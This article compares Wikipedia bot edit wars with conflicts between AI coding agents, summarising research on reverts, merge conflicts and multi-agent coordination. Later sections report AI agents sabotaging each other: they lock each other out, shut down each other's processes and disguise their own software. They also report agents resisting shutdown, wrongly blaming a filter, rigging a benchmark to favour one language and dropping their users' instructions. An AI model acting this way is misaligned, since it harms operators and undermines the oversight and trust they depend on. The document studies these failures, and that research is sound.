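Mathbot's lists also caused a dispute that was harder to settle, because people disagreed about what the lists were for. The lists linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list several articles with similar names. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links in articles, and other bots kept replacing them. Mathbot's developer thought the links were useful and asked for an exception. After two months and 17,500 words of discussion, the editors agreed that the main lists would follow the guidelines and the mathematics volunteers would keep separate lists on their own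 project pages.

Cyberbot II's task was to find references with dead links and add a link to a saved copy at the Internet Archive. In July 2016 a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put the missing part back, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. They reverted each other 41 times in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 35 times on the article about the songwriter Rico Love. In total, they made 396 reverts on 15 pages.

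All this time, Cyberbot II's edits carried the usual summary about rescuing a source. Several Wikipedians noticed the problem and told the bot's developer, who quickly switched it off, fixed the bug, and restarted the bot with a short note about what had gone wrong. The two developers had agreed all along about what their bots should do.

RussBot and Cydebot reverted each other because editors' decision to rename a category reached only Cydebot. Until August 2009, Wikipedia's category for one console's games was called "Super NES games", and a longer name, "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games", redirected to it. If an editor put an article in the longer category, RussBot moved it to the shorter one. On 20 August, editors decided to use the longer name. An administrator set Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to remove the old redirect from the longer category's page. RussBot followed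 that redirect and moved all the articles back, and Cydebot soon moved them again.

RussBot's developer, who was watching the bot closely, quickly noticed the conflict and ended it by removing the redirect. The developer also wrote to Cydebot's developer and recommended a change to prevent a repeat. Both bots had correctly followed instructions that people had left on Wikipedia's pages, but those instructions briefly contradicted each other.

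Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined. This is encouraging, but the researchers were more likely to find conflicts of that kind, because a resolved conflict usually leaves a discussion that explains it. An unnoticed conflict leaves only the reverts, so some of the 962 unexplained reverts could belong to conflicts that nobody has noticed.

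### What the two studies establish

A count of identity reverts shows how often bots undo each other's edits, but not why. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted these reverts across 13 languages, which nobody could have done by reading the edits. Their mistake was to treat the reverts as disagreements without looking at a sample. A few dozen chosen at random would probably have revealed the problem, since more than nine in ten of the reverts in the later data concerned redirects or language links.

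They were right that bots can stay in conflict for a very long time without anyone noticing. The Oxford Internet Institute drew attention to this in its press release, and the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot is a clear example. Unlike a person, a bot won't eventually complain that its work keeps disappearing, and a couple of small changes a month on a list of mathematicians are easy to overlook. Their explanation also fits that conflict fairly well, since nobody seems to have compared the two bots' rules. It doesn't fit the redirects, where the bots were following the same rule.

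Tsvetkova and Yasseri, who co-wrote the first study, accept most of the correction in *Human-machine social systems* (2024), written with colleagues. They write that long exchanges of reverts between bots rarely show a direct conflict of opinion, and are either productive maintenance or a reflection of conflicts between the bots' owners. But in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, published later that year, Yasseri still attributes the reverts to conflicting guidelines and instructions, and he doesn't discuss the replication.

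### Counting reverts between agents

A team that monitors its coding agents by counting reverts could easily repeat the first study's mistake. Suppose a company switches its program to a new database version, runs into trouble and switches back. One agent changes the version number in twelve files, and a week later another restores the old number in all twelve. The log now contains twelve identity reverts, even though the two agents never disagreed.

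It helps to count only reverts that the other agent answers in the same file within a limited time. Geiger and Halfaker applied similar conditions to 561,936 reverts, which left about 30,600, and they classified roughly nine in ten of those as maintenance. People can use a filter like this to decide where to look, but it would be a poor basis for shutting an agent down automatically.

The period over which an alarm counts reverts also matters. An alarm set for five reverts on one page in a day would probably have caught AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II on the first day. It would never have gone off for Mathbot and FrescoBot, because FrescoBot returned only every month or two. A per-page alarm might also have missed RussBot and Cydebot, which moved a whole category of articles back and forth. To catch all three conflicts, a team would need to count reverts by page and by pair of agents, over both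 short and long periods.

A revert can also count against the wrong party. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a 2021 student project by Newcomb and Mangane, examined four bots' edits from the first three weeks of January 2019. People often reverted AnomieBOT's edits to articles, but in 93% of these cases they undid somebody else's edit at the same time. Typically, one person added something badly formatted, AnomieBOT fixed the formatting, and a second person removed both the addition and the fix. Reverts would likewise count against an agent that fixed a colleague's formatting if the team later removed the colleague's work.

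But reverts by people can also be a useful warning. RonBot had wrongly added many American football players to a category for players with no declared position. Newcomb and Mangane looked at 20 of its edits that people had reverted, and 90% appeared to come from this malfunction. Users reported the problem, and the bot's operator seems to have started repairs within two or three days.

Agents would make some of this harder to measure. Geiger and Halfaker could sort edit summaries because bots repeat fixed phrases, but a coding agent can word each commit message differently. The message may also describe what the agent was trying to do rather than what it did, as with Cyberbot II, so a monitor has to compare the files themselves. An agent that rewrites another agent's function seldom restores the earlier file exactly, so a count of identity reverts would miss the overwriting while still including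 the harmless database change.

A better test of conflict is probably whether anyone made a new decision between an edit and its revert. Somebody had renamed the article on Japan and the United States before each bot updated the redirect, so there was no conflict. Nobody had decided anything new about link formats between Mathbot's edits and FrescoBot's, or about references between AnomieBOT's and Cyberbot II's. RussBot and Cydebot kept moving the same articles after a single decision. Wikipedia records renamings and category decisions, so a researcher can check this. A researcher could do the same for a repository only if each commit were linked to the request it was meant to carry out.

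## Coding agents whose changes overlap

When one Wikipedia bot undoes another's edit, it starts from a page that contains that edit. Coding agents, by contrast, often start from the same version of a program and work on separate copies, so neither sees the other's changes until somebody merges them. Those changes can conflict even if the agents' operators want the same thing.

The result may be a merge conflict, a semantic conflict that Git doesn't detect, or duplicated work. Suppose two users complain that a program's list of names puts "Zoe" before "adam", and two agents set out to fix it. If one rewrites the line that sorts the list and the other adds a sorting function in a new file, both branches may merge cleanly, leaving the program with two fixes for the same problem.

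### Merge conflicts with the rest of the project

Merge conflicts are the easiest collisions to count, because Git detects them. Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. The agents are OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging the 142,652 of these pull requests that nobody had merged. For each one, their software tried to merge the agent's work into the target branch in Git, without saving the result, and recorded whether the merge succeeded. They used the current state of the target branch if the pull request was still open, or its state when the pull request was closed. Deleted repositories and missing commits ruled out 35,626 cases. Merge conflicts occurred in 29,609 of the remaining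 107,026, or 27.67%.

The conflict rate rose with the size of the change, from about 10% for pull requests that changed around two lines to nearly 30% for those that changed around 25, then levelled off at about a third. It also varied by agent, from about 15% for Copilot to about 32% for Codex.

The 27.67% is probably too high as an estimate of how often agents' work collides. It covers unmerged pull requests, which make up only about 15% of AIDev. Some of these may have stayed unmerged because they had conflicts, and others may have developed conflicts after they were abandoned, as the project kept changing. Ogenrwot and Businge left out merged pull requests because Git doesn't preserve conflicts resolved before the merge, so nobody knows how many of those had conflicts. They also merged each pull request with the project, not with another agent's changes, so a conflict could be with a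 person's work.

They haven't analysed pull requests by people yet, but plan to do so next. They cite research by Ghiotto and colleagues on 2,731 Java projects, in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work. But those were merges that people completed, so the two figures can't show whether agents cause more conflicts than programmers do.

### Two agents at once

In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) merged agents' pull requests with each other. They used the 33,596 pull requests in the AIDev dataset that came from 2,807 popular repositories. About 79% of these were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository, which gave 580,913 overlapping pairs. Only 2,896 pairs (0.5%) involved two different agents, and they came from 122 repositories.

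Ten very busy repositories accounted for 91% of all the pairs, so the researchers sampled one pair per repository to keep those ten from dominating the result. They chose 747 pairs and managed to test 716:

| Pair | Pairs tested | Merge conflicts | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| Different agents | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

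It isn't clear why different agents conflicted twice as often. Some operators may have given the same task to two products to compare them, which would make a conflict very likely. Repositories with several agents may also differ from the rest in other ways. Xu and colleagues didn't match the pairs by task, so we can't use their data to distinguish between these explanations.

"Same agent" here means the same product, so two Codex sessions count as one agent even if they work for two people who have never met. The 0.5% shows only that different products rarely overlapped. Agents with different operators may have overlapped more often.

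About 42% of the conflicts Git reported were structural, meaning the two agents' changes conflicted over a whole file. In 26.8% of all reported conflicts, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted or moved, and in 15.1% both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Choosing between lines won't resolve a structural conflict, because somebody first has to decide whether the file should exist. Most of the rest were ordinary overlapping edits.

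These figures describe an early period. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents opened more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, about 18 times the total in AIDev. Overlaps between different agents may well be more common now.

### Work done twice

Duplicated work often merges without trouble or is never merged. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) read a sample of 600 rejected agent pull requests for *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* to find out why each had failed. Of the 562 still accessible, 142 were duplicates, meaning a maintainer had pointed to another pull request with the same change. Only neglect was a more common reason, with 228 cases, while 99 pull requests failed the project's automated checks.

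Some of these duplicates weren't collisions between agents working in parallel. In one case, a maintainer closed a pull request because a later one combined several changes. An operator who dislikes an agent's first attempt may also ask for another. But the sample misses duplicates that never became pull requests. An agent that abandons a duplicate early leaves no trace in the project's history, as Sarkar (2026) points out in *Before the Pull Request*.

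Sarkar simulated 32 simple programs that picked freely from a shared pool of tasks, and 78% of the tasks they completed were ones another program had already finished. The programs weren't language models, and the share rose with the number of programs competing for the pool, so the 78% figure can't be used to estimate duplication in real projects. But the simulation shows that duplication can grow quickly when nobody keeps a shared record of finished work.

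### Changes that fail only together

Semantic conflicts are harder to measure, since someone has to run the combined program. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads prices from a database. One agent adds a cache, a temporary copy of prices that is faster to read, and changes the existing update function to clear that copy. Meanwhile, a second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them cleanly. But if someone uses the new function to cut a price from 100 to 80, the program may go on showing 100, because the new function doesn't clear the cache.

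Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to detect such failures. They run the same tests on each change alone and on the two combined, and count the tests that fail only on the combination:

Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

F_A and F_B are the sets of tests that fail with each change alone, and F_AB is the set that fails with both. If test 3 fails with the first change alone, and tests 3 and 7 fail with both, only test 7 counts, so Δ is 1. At first the researchers ran each change alone only on its own task's tests, but ran the combination on both tasks' tests. If one change broke the other task's test by itself, the failure therefore looked like a semantic conflict between the two changes.

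They applied the measure to 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. Agents redid both tasks in each pair from a common starting version. In 834 runs, combining the two resulting changes caused a new failure only once.

They then built harder cases from 12 small Django functions, such as one that converts the letters in a phone number to digits. A script made three versions of each function, one with a new name, one with an added required argument and one with a different type of result. An agent running GPT-5.5, which wasn't told about the change, wrote new code that used the function. They ran each case three times, and 105 of the 108 runs (97%) failed only after the merge. When the agent received a message describing the change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) succeeded. In some of the others, the agent edited the function to deal with the new argument,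 which caused a merge conflict.

Neither result is a real-world rate. The 97% was almost inevitable, because the script always broke the function and the task always required the agent to use it. The 82% also depends on a complete and accurate message about a finished change, whereas agents working in parallel might have only a plan or a partial draft to share. The single failure in 834 runs probably understates the real rate, because the Django pairs came from changes that reviewers had already accepted, perhaps after making them compatible, and the researchers had excluded pairs with merge conflicts. Xia and colleagues conclude that measuring a realistic rate would require records of parallel work from before anyone reviews or repairs it.

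*CodeCRDT* (2025) reports rougher measurements for software that automatically merges agents' simultaneous edits, character by character. A manual check of 60 runs found semantic conflicts in roughly 5–10% of them, although no merge had failed. The same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which are hard to reconcile with the overall rate.

Newer models still make such mistakes. In one case from *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), several agents running GPT-6.1 Sol were building a program together. One agent called another's module with an argument it didn't accept, and 34 tests failed until a third agent fixed the module. Because a single wrong call caused all 34 failures, the number of failed tests doesn't tell us how many conflicts occurred.

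### Collisions compared with edit wars

Unlike edit wars, these collisions happen because the agents haven't seen each other's changes. A short message prevented most of the failures in Xia and colleagues' constructed cases. Showing the page again won't help two editors fighting over the bridge's opening date, because they have already read and rejected each other's versions.

Having agents take turns helps too. *CooperBench* (2026) is a set of tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same starting version. *Claim Plane* (2026) reports results for 30 of its feature pairs, each run three times. On the pairs labelled as conflicting, both features worked in 3 of 45 runs when the agents worked in parallel and in 27 of 45 when they worked one after the other. On the other pairs, both features worked in 18 of 45 runs either way. The agents failed many tasks for unrelated reasons, but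 working at the same time accounted for most of the difference on the conflicting pairs.

Collisions also differ from the bots' routine maintenance. When DarknessBot undid Xqbot's redirect, it was carrying out a newer decision and nothing was broken. A collision needs repair, but usually only once, because whoever merges second can adapt to the first change. It starts to resemble an edit war if one agent resolves the conflict by deleting the other's lines and the other agent restores them.

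Researchers can look for that pattern with a version of Wikipedia's reciprocated revert. Mediratta and colleagues count a "redo" when one agent removes at least three lines that another added and the next turn restores them. Because this measure compares lines rather than whole versions, it also detects partial reverts.

How long an edit survives can also be measured for code, but the results depend heavily on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines of code from agents and people. When they treated every line as independent, they found in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories that programmers or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. They found this in only 3 of the 22 after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together.

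Sumi and colleagues' controversy score M would be harder to adapt because it weights each pair of opponents by their number of edits, and commit counts depend on how a project handles pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found only 843 commits that could be traced to Codex, although AIDev has 814,522 of its pull requests. Many projects squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which can erase the agent's name. The counts for Claude Code were 850,157 commits and only 5,137 pull requests. Researchers will miss many pairs of opponents whether they use commits or pull requests.

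A count of reverts also misses most of the collisions described here. Somebody can resolve a merge conflict before merging, a maintainer can close a duplicate, and a later change can repair a wrong function call, all without a revert.

### Whether agents revert each other

There is little evidence so far of agents reverting each other's merged work. Ehsani and colleagues count only 16 reverts among 33,596 agent pull requests. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) reports 88 links from one agent pull request to another in the same set. About ten of these were reverts and 46% were fixes. In 84 of the 88, the agent linked to its own earlier pull request, so at most four were reverts between different agents. This count would miss reverts that didn't link to the original pull request.

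Khosravani and Mockus compared how often commits by agents and by people were later reverted. Claude Code's commits were reverted less often than people's (1.1% against 1.6%), but those of another agent, OpenHands, were reverted more often than people's (1.38% against 1.03%). They didn't report who made the reverts.

Studies of later changes also find that when agents modify agent-written code, it is mostly their own. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, identified 263 fixes to merged agent pull requests. The original agent made 69.6% of them, people made 27.4%, and a different agent or a bot made 3.0%. Rahman and colleagues counted all later changes, not only fixes, and found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code. In 85 of the 88 cases where an agent modified Devin's code, that agent was Devin.

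These studies, too, identify agents by product. If one person's Codex session reverts changes made by another person's Codex session, the revert appears in the data as Codex correcting itself. Wikipedia's page histories would have the same problem if they listed each editor's browser instead of their username.

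## Coding agents with incompatible instructions

Showing each agent the other's change prevents many collisions. It helps less when their operators want different things from the same code, because an agent may have to undo the other's change to finish its own task. *Claim Plane* calls this an authority conflict, in which two agents claim incompatible rights over the same part of a program or rely on incompatible assumptions about it. The conflict exists before either agent edits anything, so a tool that compares finished changes will detect it late or not at all.

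In a 2026 experiment, Mediratta and colleagues gave pairs of agents requests that seemed incompatible but could be reconciled. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which no result could satisfy all three agents' orders, and they came much closer to an edit war than the pairs did.

### How ParallACT pairs its tasks

Mediratta and colleagues built ParallACT, a test set of 155 pairs of requests from 11 open-source projects. Request A in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing collection of tasks from real software projects. Request B is something another programmer might ask for in the same code, and neither request mentions the other. The researchers wrote request B themselves for 27 pairs and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, write it for the other 128, then checked every pair by hand.

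In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requests change the same piece of code. Each pair comes with a solution to A, a solution to B and a joint solution to both. The researchers kept a pair only if it passed five checks:

- The original program fails the tests for both requests.
- Each separate solution passes the tests for its own request.
- Applying the two separate solutions one after the other fails the combined tests.
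- Merging them in Git also fails the combined tests.
- The joint solution passes the combined tests.

One pair of requests concerns `isidentifier`, a function in the automation tool Ansible that checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name. Request A is to apply the same strict rules in Python 2 and Python 3, including rejecting names with accented letters, such as "křížek". Request B is to add an optional setting that allows names with dots, such as "foo.bar", if every part is valid. An agent with request A rewrites the function's body, an agent with request B adds the setting to the old body, and Git reports a merge conflict. The joint solution keeps the new setting and applies the strict rules to each part of the name.

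In each of the 70 complementary pairs, the two requests depend on each other. In one pair, request A is to make a security scanner recognise a certain line of network switches, and request B is to label the software on those switches correctly. The test passes only if both changes are present and B's code can read the output of A's code.

### Working in parallel and taking turns

Mediratta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. They also tested three models anyone can download on all 155 pairs, running each model in two coding agents. Agents working in parallel started from the same version of the project and couldn't see each other's edits. The researchers then combined the edits in three ways: applying both sets, merging them in Git, and having a small model resolve any conflicts. They counted a success if any of the three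 methods produced a program that passed the tests.

The table gives the results for Opus 4.8. Cost is the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), weighted by price and compared with a single agent's.

| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs solved | Complementary pairs solved | Cost on contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one turn each | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
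| Two agents, two turns each | 50% | 80% | 1.88 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Parallel, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, free messaging | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Parallel, messaging at set points | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
| Parallel, messaging and knowing both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

Two agents that didn't know about each other solved 8 of the 50 contradictory pairs, compared with 31 for a single agent given both requests. Bad code doesn't explain most of this gap. In a further experiment, agents could run the tests for their own requests while they worked. Each agent's code passed its own tests in 98% of pairs, but the combined program passed both sets in only 38%. A single agent given both requests and both sets of tests solved 98%.

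The 16% is low partly because the researchers discarded every pair that a simple merge of the separate solutions could solve. They point out that ParallACT doesn't measure how often agents clash in real projects. The differences between the arrangements are more informative.

Taking turns recovered most of the loss. When the agent with request B started from the other's finished work, the pair succeeded 54% of the time, at almost the same cost as working in parallel. In the Ansible example, two Opus 4.8 agents succeeded whenever they took turns and failed whenever they worked in parallel.

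Giving each agent another turn raised the cost from 1.18 to 1.88 times a single agent's, with no clear benefit. The success rate fell from 54% to 50%, a difference of only two pairs. The downloadable models solved an average of 60% of the contradictory pairs when each agent had one turn, the same as a single agent given both requests, and 52% when each had two turns. Order also mattered for these models, which solved only 46% when the agent with request B went first.

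Agents may be able to agree among themselves on whose change goes first. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a standard way for agents with different operators to communicate, includes a demonstration with two agents. One chose to fix a security bug, and the other to remove duplicated code from some of the same files. Each announced its plan, and when asked separately about the overlap, both answered that the security fix should go first. This is a single staged example with an easy answer, and because both changes could stay, the agents had to agree only on their order.

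Mediratta and colleagues consider turn-taking impractical for large projects because each of 100 agents would have to wait for the other 99. That is true if the whole project shares a single queue. Agents working on unrelated code wouldn't need to wait for each other, but somebody would have to know in advance which code each agent would change.

### Messages that agents didn't read or follow

Agents that can't take turns might talk to each other instead. When Opus 4.8 was told that another agent was at work, its success on contradictory pairs rose from 16% to 26%, though with only 50 pairs the difference could be chance. Telling the downloadable models made no difference on average. Letting the agents exchange messages helped a little. Opus 4.8 did best, at 32%, when each agent had its own inbox and instructions to check in with the other at set points. That setup cost more than twice as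 much as a single agent.

Mediratta and colleagues examined what Opus 4.8 agents wrote to each other to find out why the messages helped so little. The two agents wrote to each other in 94% of runs, and most sent their first message before they started editing. But they never read about a third of the messages, and they read only 21–23% before making their first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. The agents mostly checked for messages at the beginning and end of their work, so an early warning could go unread until it was too late to help.

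In 88% of the conversations about contradictory requests, the agents discussed the code they both needed, and in 59% they agreed on something specific, such as a function's name or which of them would edit it. These figures exclude runs in which each agent knew the other's request. Pairs of agents that reached an agreement succeeded in 36% of runs, compared with 24% for the rest.

In 61% of the runs where the agents reached an agreement, their changes still produced a merge conflict, and only 19% of the runs with such a conflict succeeded. Some agents agreed on a design and then both edited the same function to implement it. Others caused conflicts with small style changes, such as different quotation marks or variable names. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other. Two Wikipedia editors who agreed on a talk page could make the same mistakes, but the second to save would see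 the other's text.

Success rose to 56% when each agent received the other's request word for word. In 85% of these conversations about contradictory pairs, the agents assigned the disputed code to one of them, and merge conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. Some pairs may have been easier to divide, so assigning an owner may not explain the whole difference. In 15% of runs, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, which amounts to using a single agent.

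The improvement may have had causes besides knowing the other agent's request. The researchers also told these agents that somebody would merge their changes and that both requests had to work afterwards. They gave the agents a command that waited up to 90 seconds for a message, too. The prompts for ordinary messaging included none of this. *CooperBench* reports that many agents did not coordinate until they had started writing code, but that most coordinated while planning once the prompt explained that their branches would be merged. Some of the failures in ParallACT may therefore have happened because agents did not know why they needed to coordinate.

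Even at 56%, having the agents talk to each other achieved about as much as having one wait for the other to finish, and it cost more than twice as much.

### Overwriting and the edit history

Agents that take turns can see each other's work, so they can also remove it. Mediratta and colleagues followed each added line from turn to turn. Besides redos, in which one agent restores lines that the other has removed, they used two measures:

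- Survival is the share of the first agent's added lines that are still in the final program.
- An overwrite is a hand-off in which the next agent removes at least half of the lines that the previous agent has just added.

If one agent adds 40 lines and the next deletes 25 of them, the deletion is an overwrite. If the first agent then restores those 25 lines, the run also contains a redo. All three measures compare only text, so they don't distinguish between deleting a feature and rewriting it in better code.

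On contradictory pairs, 79% of the first agent's lines survived, and the second agent overwrote the first's work in 23% of hand-offs. On complementary pairs, the figures were 95% and 5%. After an overwrite, the first agent's request passed its tests in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise. The second agent's request was about as likely to pass either way. Overwriting therefore seems to have hurt one operator without helping the other, although agents may have overwritten more often when the tasks were harder to combine.

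In some runs, the researchers let agents see only the current files. In others, agents could also read the Git history, which showed what the other agent had changed. With the history, overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, and redos rose from 15% to 39% of the runs with repeated turns. Both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had expected the history to make agents more careful with each other's work, not less.

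The transcripts suggest two reasons. An agent that could see in the Git history who had added some code often compared the code with its own request, decided it was a failed attempt at the same task and replaced it. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it. The history also made it easy for agents to bring back their own earlier versions. They used Git's commands for restoring old work in 31% of redos with history and 7% without.

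Wikipedia's visible history could calm a dispute, because an editor can read the reason for a change before undoing it, but it could also make the dispute worse, because saved versions make reverting easy. Researchers can't easily separate these effects on Wikipedia, where every editor can see the history. Mediratta and colleagues compared agents on the same tasks with and without a visible history, and found that having it made disputes worse overall.

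That result may depend on how the researchers worded the prompt. They told the next agent that another agent had already worked on the files and to continue from there, but not that the other agent had a different request. The next agent could reasonably mistake the earlier changes for an unfinished attempt at its own task. Agents might behave differently if the history included the request behind each change. The researchers tested revealing the other agent's request only when agents worked in parallel, not when they took turns.

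The extra overwriting also did little harm to Opus 4.8's final results. After a single hand-off, it solved 50% of contradictory pairs with history and 54% without. The overwriting had a larger effect on whose request got done. With history, each request passed its own tests in 80% of runs when its agent went second and 62–64% when its agent went first. Without history, the figures were 74–76% and 66–74%. The last agent keeps this advantage because the experiment stops after a fixed number of turns, whereas in a real repository the other agent could take another turn.

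### Three agents and one backend

In each run of its test, Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a Python backend, the part of an online service that runs on a server, in another programming language. One agent had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript, and none of them knew about the others at first. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the backend was on a fourth machine that they shared. Each run lasted four hours, so the agents could return to the backend repeatedly. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, after noticing similar behaviour in real use.

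ParallACT's agents could satisfy both operators by finding a better design. But in this case, the backend could move to only one of the languages, just as a Wikipedia article can have only one title. The agents were also working on a running service rather than on separate branches, so each could see its work disappear.

With every model, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They shut down each other's programs, cut off each other's access to the machine and disguised their own software. Some of this sabotage ran without an agent deciding on each step.

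Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents refused to take part any longer.
- Truce: all three agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way.
- Not settled: the conflict had not ended when the four hours were up.

With Claude Mythos 5, the newest model that Anthropic compares in detail, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were among the dozens that never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

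Before many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They apologised in commit messages or text files, removed their sabotage, explained the problem and asked for a human to decide. This is close to what editors are supposed to do under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, except that editors should start talking before they have done much damage.

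The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. The apology might not reassure a team whose service went down during the fight.

### When every side has an administrator's powers

The agents could lock each other out because they had administrator-level access to the shared machine. Most people in a Wikipedia edit war can't block their opponents, and administrators aren't supposed to do so in their own content disputes, so both sides can usually keep reverting each other.

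If every editor of the bridge article could instead block every other, the editor who wanted 1889 would have good reason to block her opponent before he blocked her, and the date in the article would depend on who acted first. Anthropic doesn't report a version of the test in which agents lacked these powers, so it is unknown how many of the conflicts that ended by force would have ended differently.

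Administrator access also helps explain why the more capable models weren't always more peaceful. To end the conflict well, an agent has to ask what the others are trying to do and be willing to stop. Locking them out takes technical skill, which the Mythos models had plenty of, and Anthropic found that they often shut out the other agents before settling anything constructively. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were less capable, but they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating. So a more capable model may be quicker both to understand the conflict and to win it by force. Without administrator access, some of that technical skill would matter less.

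An earlier accident suggests that Mythos 5's record depends on the situation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a faulty setup that sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents in the same folder to solve mathematics problems. The agents had no conflicting instructions, but they shared files and a limit on how often they could use a service. Many shut down other agents and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly blamed a filter that they thought was reacting to certain words. Anthropic's monitoring found no other such case in its internal use of the model, and a single case doesn't show how often this happens. But the same model later reached a truce in nearly every run, and in both cases agents misunderstood why something was interfering with their work.

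A truce can also be a poor result for the operators. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest backend. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. After losing, the Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up on their users' instructions. Unlike Wikipedia editors, who concede their own arguments, these agents were conceding on behalf of their users. An operator who asked for Go because nobody on the team knew Rust would gain nothing from even a fair speed test.

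These agents stopped fighting because they stopped carrying out their orders, which never changed, whereas the editors in Török and colleagues' model stop because their aims move closer together. Coding agents can also escalate. Mathbot and FrescoBot could neither give up nor escalate, so their behavior was easier to predict than that of two coding agents given the same conflicting instructions.

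All three agents in each run were copies of one model, and Anthropic notes that copies tend to behave alike in the same situation. This may have made truces easier, because a proposal that seemed fair to one copy of Mythos 5 would probably seem fair to the others. In a run that mixed models, a Mythos 5 agent that offered a truce to an agent as persistent as Opus 4.6 might get locked out.

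## Limits on reverting: the three-revert rule

Anthropic's three agents could undo each other's work any number of times during their four-hour run. Wikipedia has limited reverts since 2004, and administrators can block editors who exceed the limit, even if those editors are right about the content. Administrators can apply the rule mostly by counting reverts, so it is one of the easier Wikipedia rules to copy into a repository.

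### What the rule forbids

Wikipedia's edit warring policy limits each editor to three reverts on a page in any 24 hours. An edit counts as a revert if it undoes other people's work in whole or in part, by any method, so retyping the old year in the bridge article counts as much as clicking "undo". The reverts can involve different material. An editor who removes four unrelated additions by four people from one page in a day has broken the rule, unless an exemption applies. But several reverting edits in a row count as one if nobody else edits in between.

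Reverts from all of a person's accounts count together, and the limit covers every page on the site, including talk pages. Administrators usually treat a fourth revert just outside the 24-hour window as edit warring too. They can also block an editor for edit warring after fewer than three reverts, because the rule doesn't entitle anyone to three.

Some reverts are exempt from the rule. Editors may undo their own edits, obvious vandalism, unambiguous spam, and edits that banned users make in violation of their bans. They may also remove clear copyright violations, clearly illegal content, and libellous or poorly sourced claims about living people. Editors who rely on an exemption are supposed to explain it where others can see it, and the policy's advice in doubtful cases is not to revert.

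Wikipedia's software doesn't detect violations. Somebody has to notice one, perhaps warn the editor, and report it on a noticeboard that administrators watch. Administrators usually block an editor for 24 hours for a first violation and longer for repeat violations. An editor who exceeds the limit by mistake can undo her own last revert, and the administrator may then decide not to block her.

### How a guideline became enforceable

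In March 2004, arbitrators put an editor called Wik on three months' probation, during which he could get a 24-hour ban for reverting a page more than three times in a day, according to Wikipedia's *March 14, 2004* (2004), a page of community news. For everyone else, the three-revert limit was still only a guideline, with no general way to enforce it.

In spring 2004, Wikipedians tried to enforce the three-revert rule with quickpolls, fast votes on what to do about a problem user. An editor called Cyan complained on Wikipedia's quickpolls talk page (2004) that the votes turned enforcement into a popularity contest. Another editor, who had voted to ban both sides of a dispute, was frustrated that one side escaped because voters thought it was right. The trial ran from March to June and then fell into disuse, according to Wikipedia's quickpolls page. In November 2004, editors voted to let administrators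 enforce the limit with blocks, so administrators could count the reverts and act without a vote on each case.

People then argued about how to count reverts. *Three-revert rule*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper The Signpost, describes an early case in which an administrator blocked both sides of an edit war over the article "Race". One of the blocked editors, the long-time contributor Steve Rubenstein, asked how literally administrators should apply the rule, and others debated whether reverts of different material should count. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, favoured a fairly literal reading because it kept enforcement simple. He admitted that a mechanical rule had unfortunate side effects but thought it was worth having. The current policy follows the literal reading.

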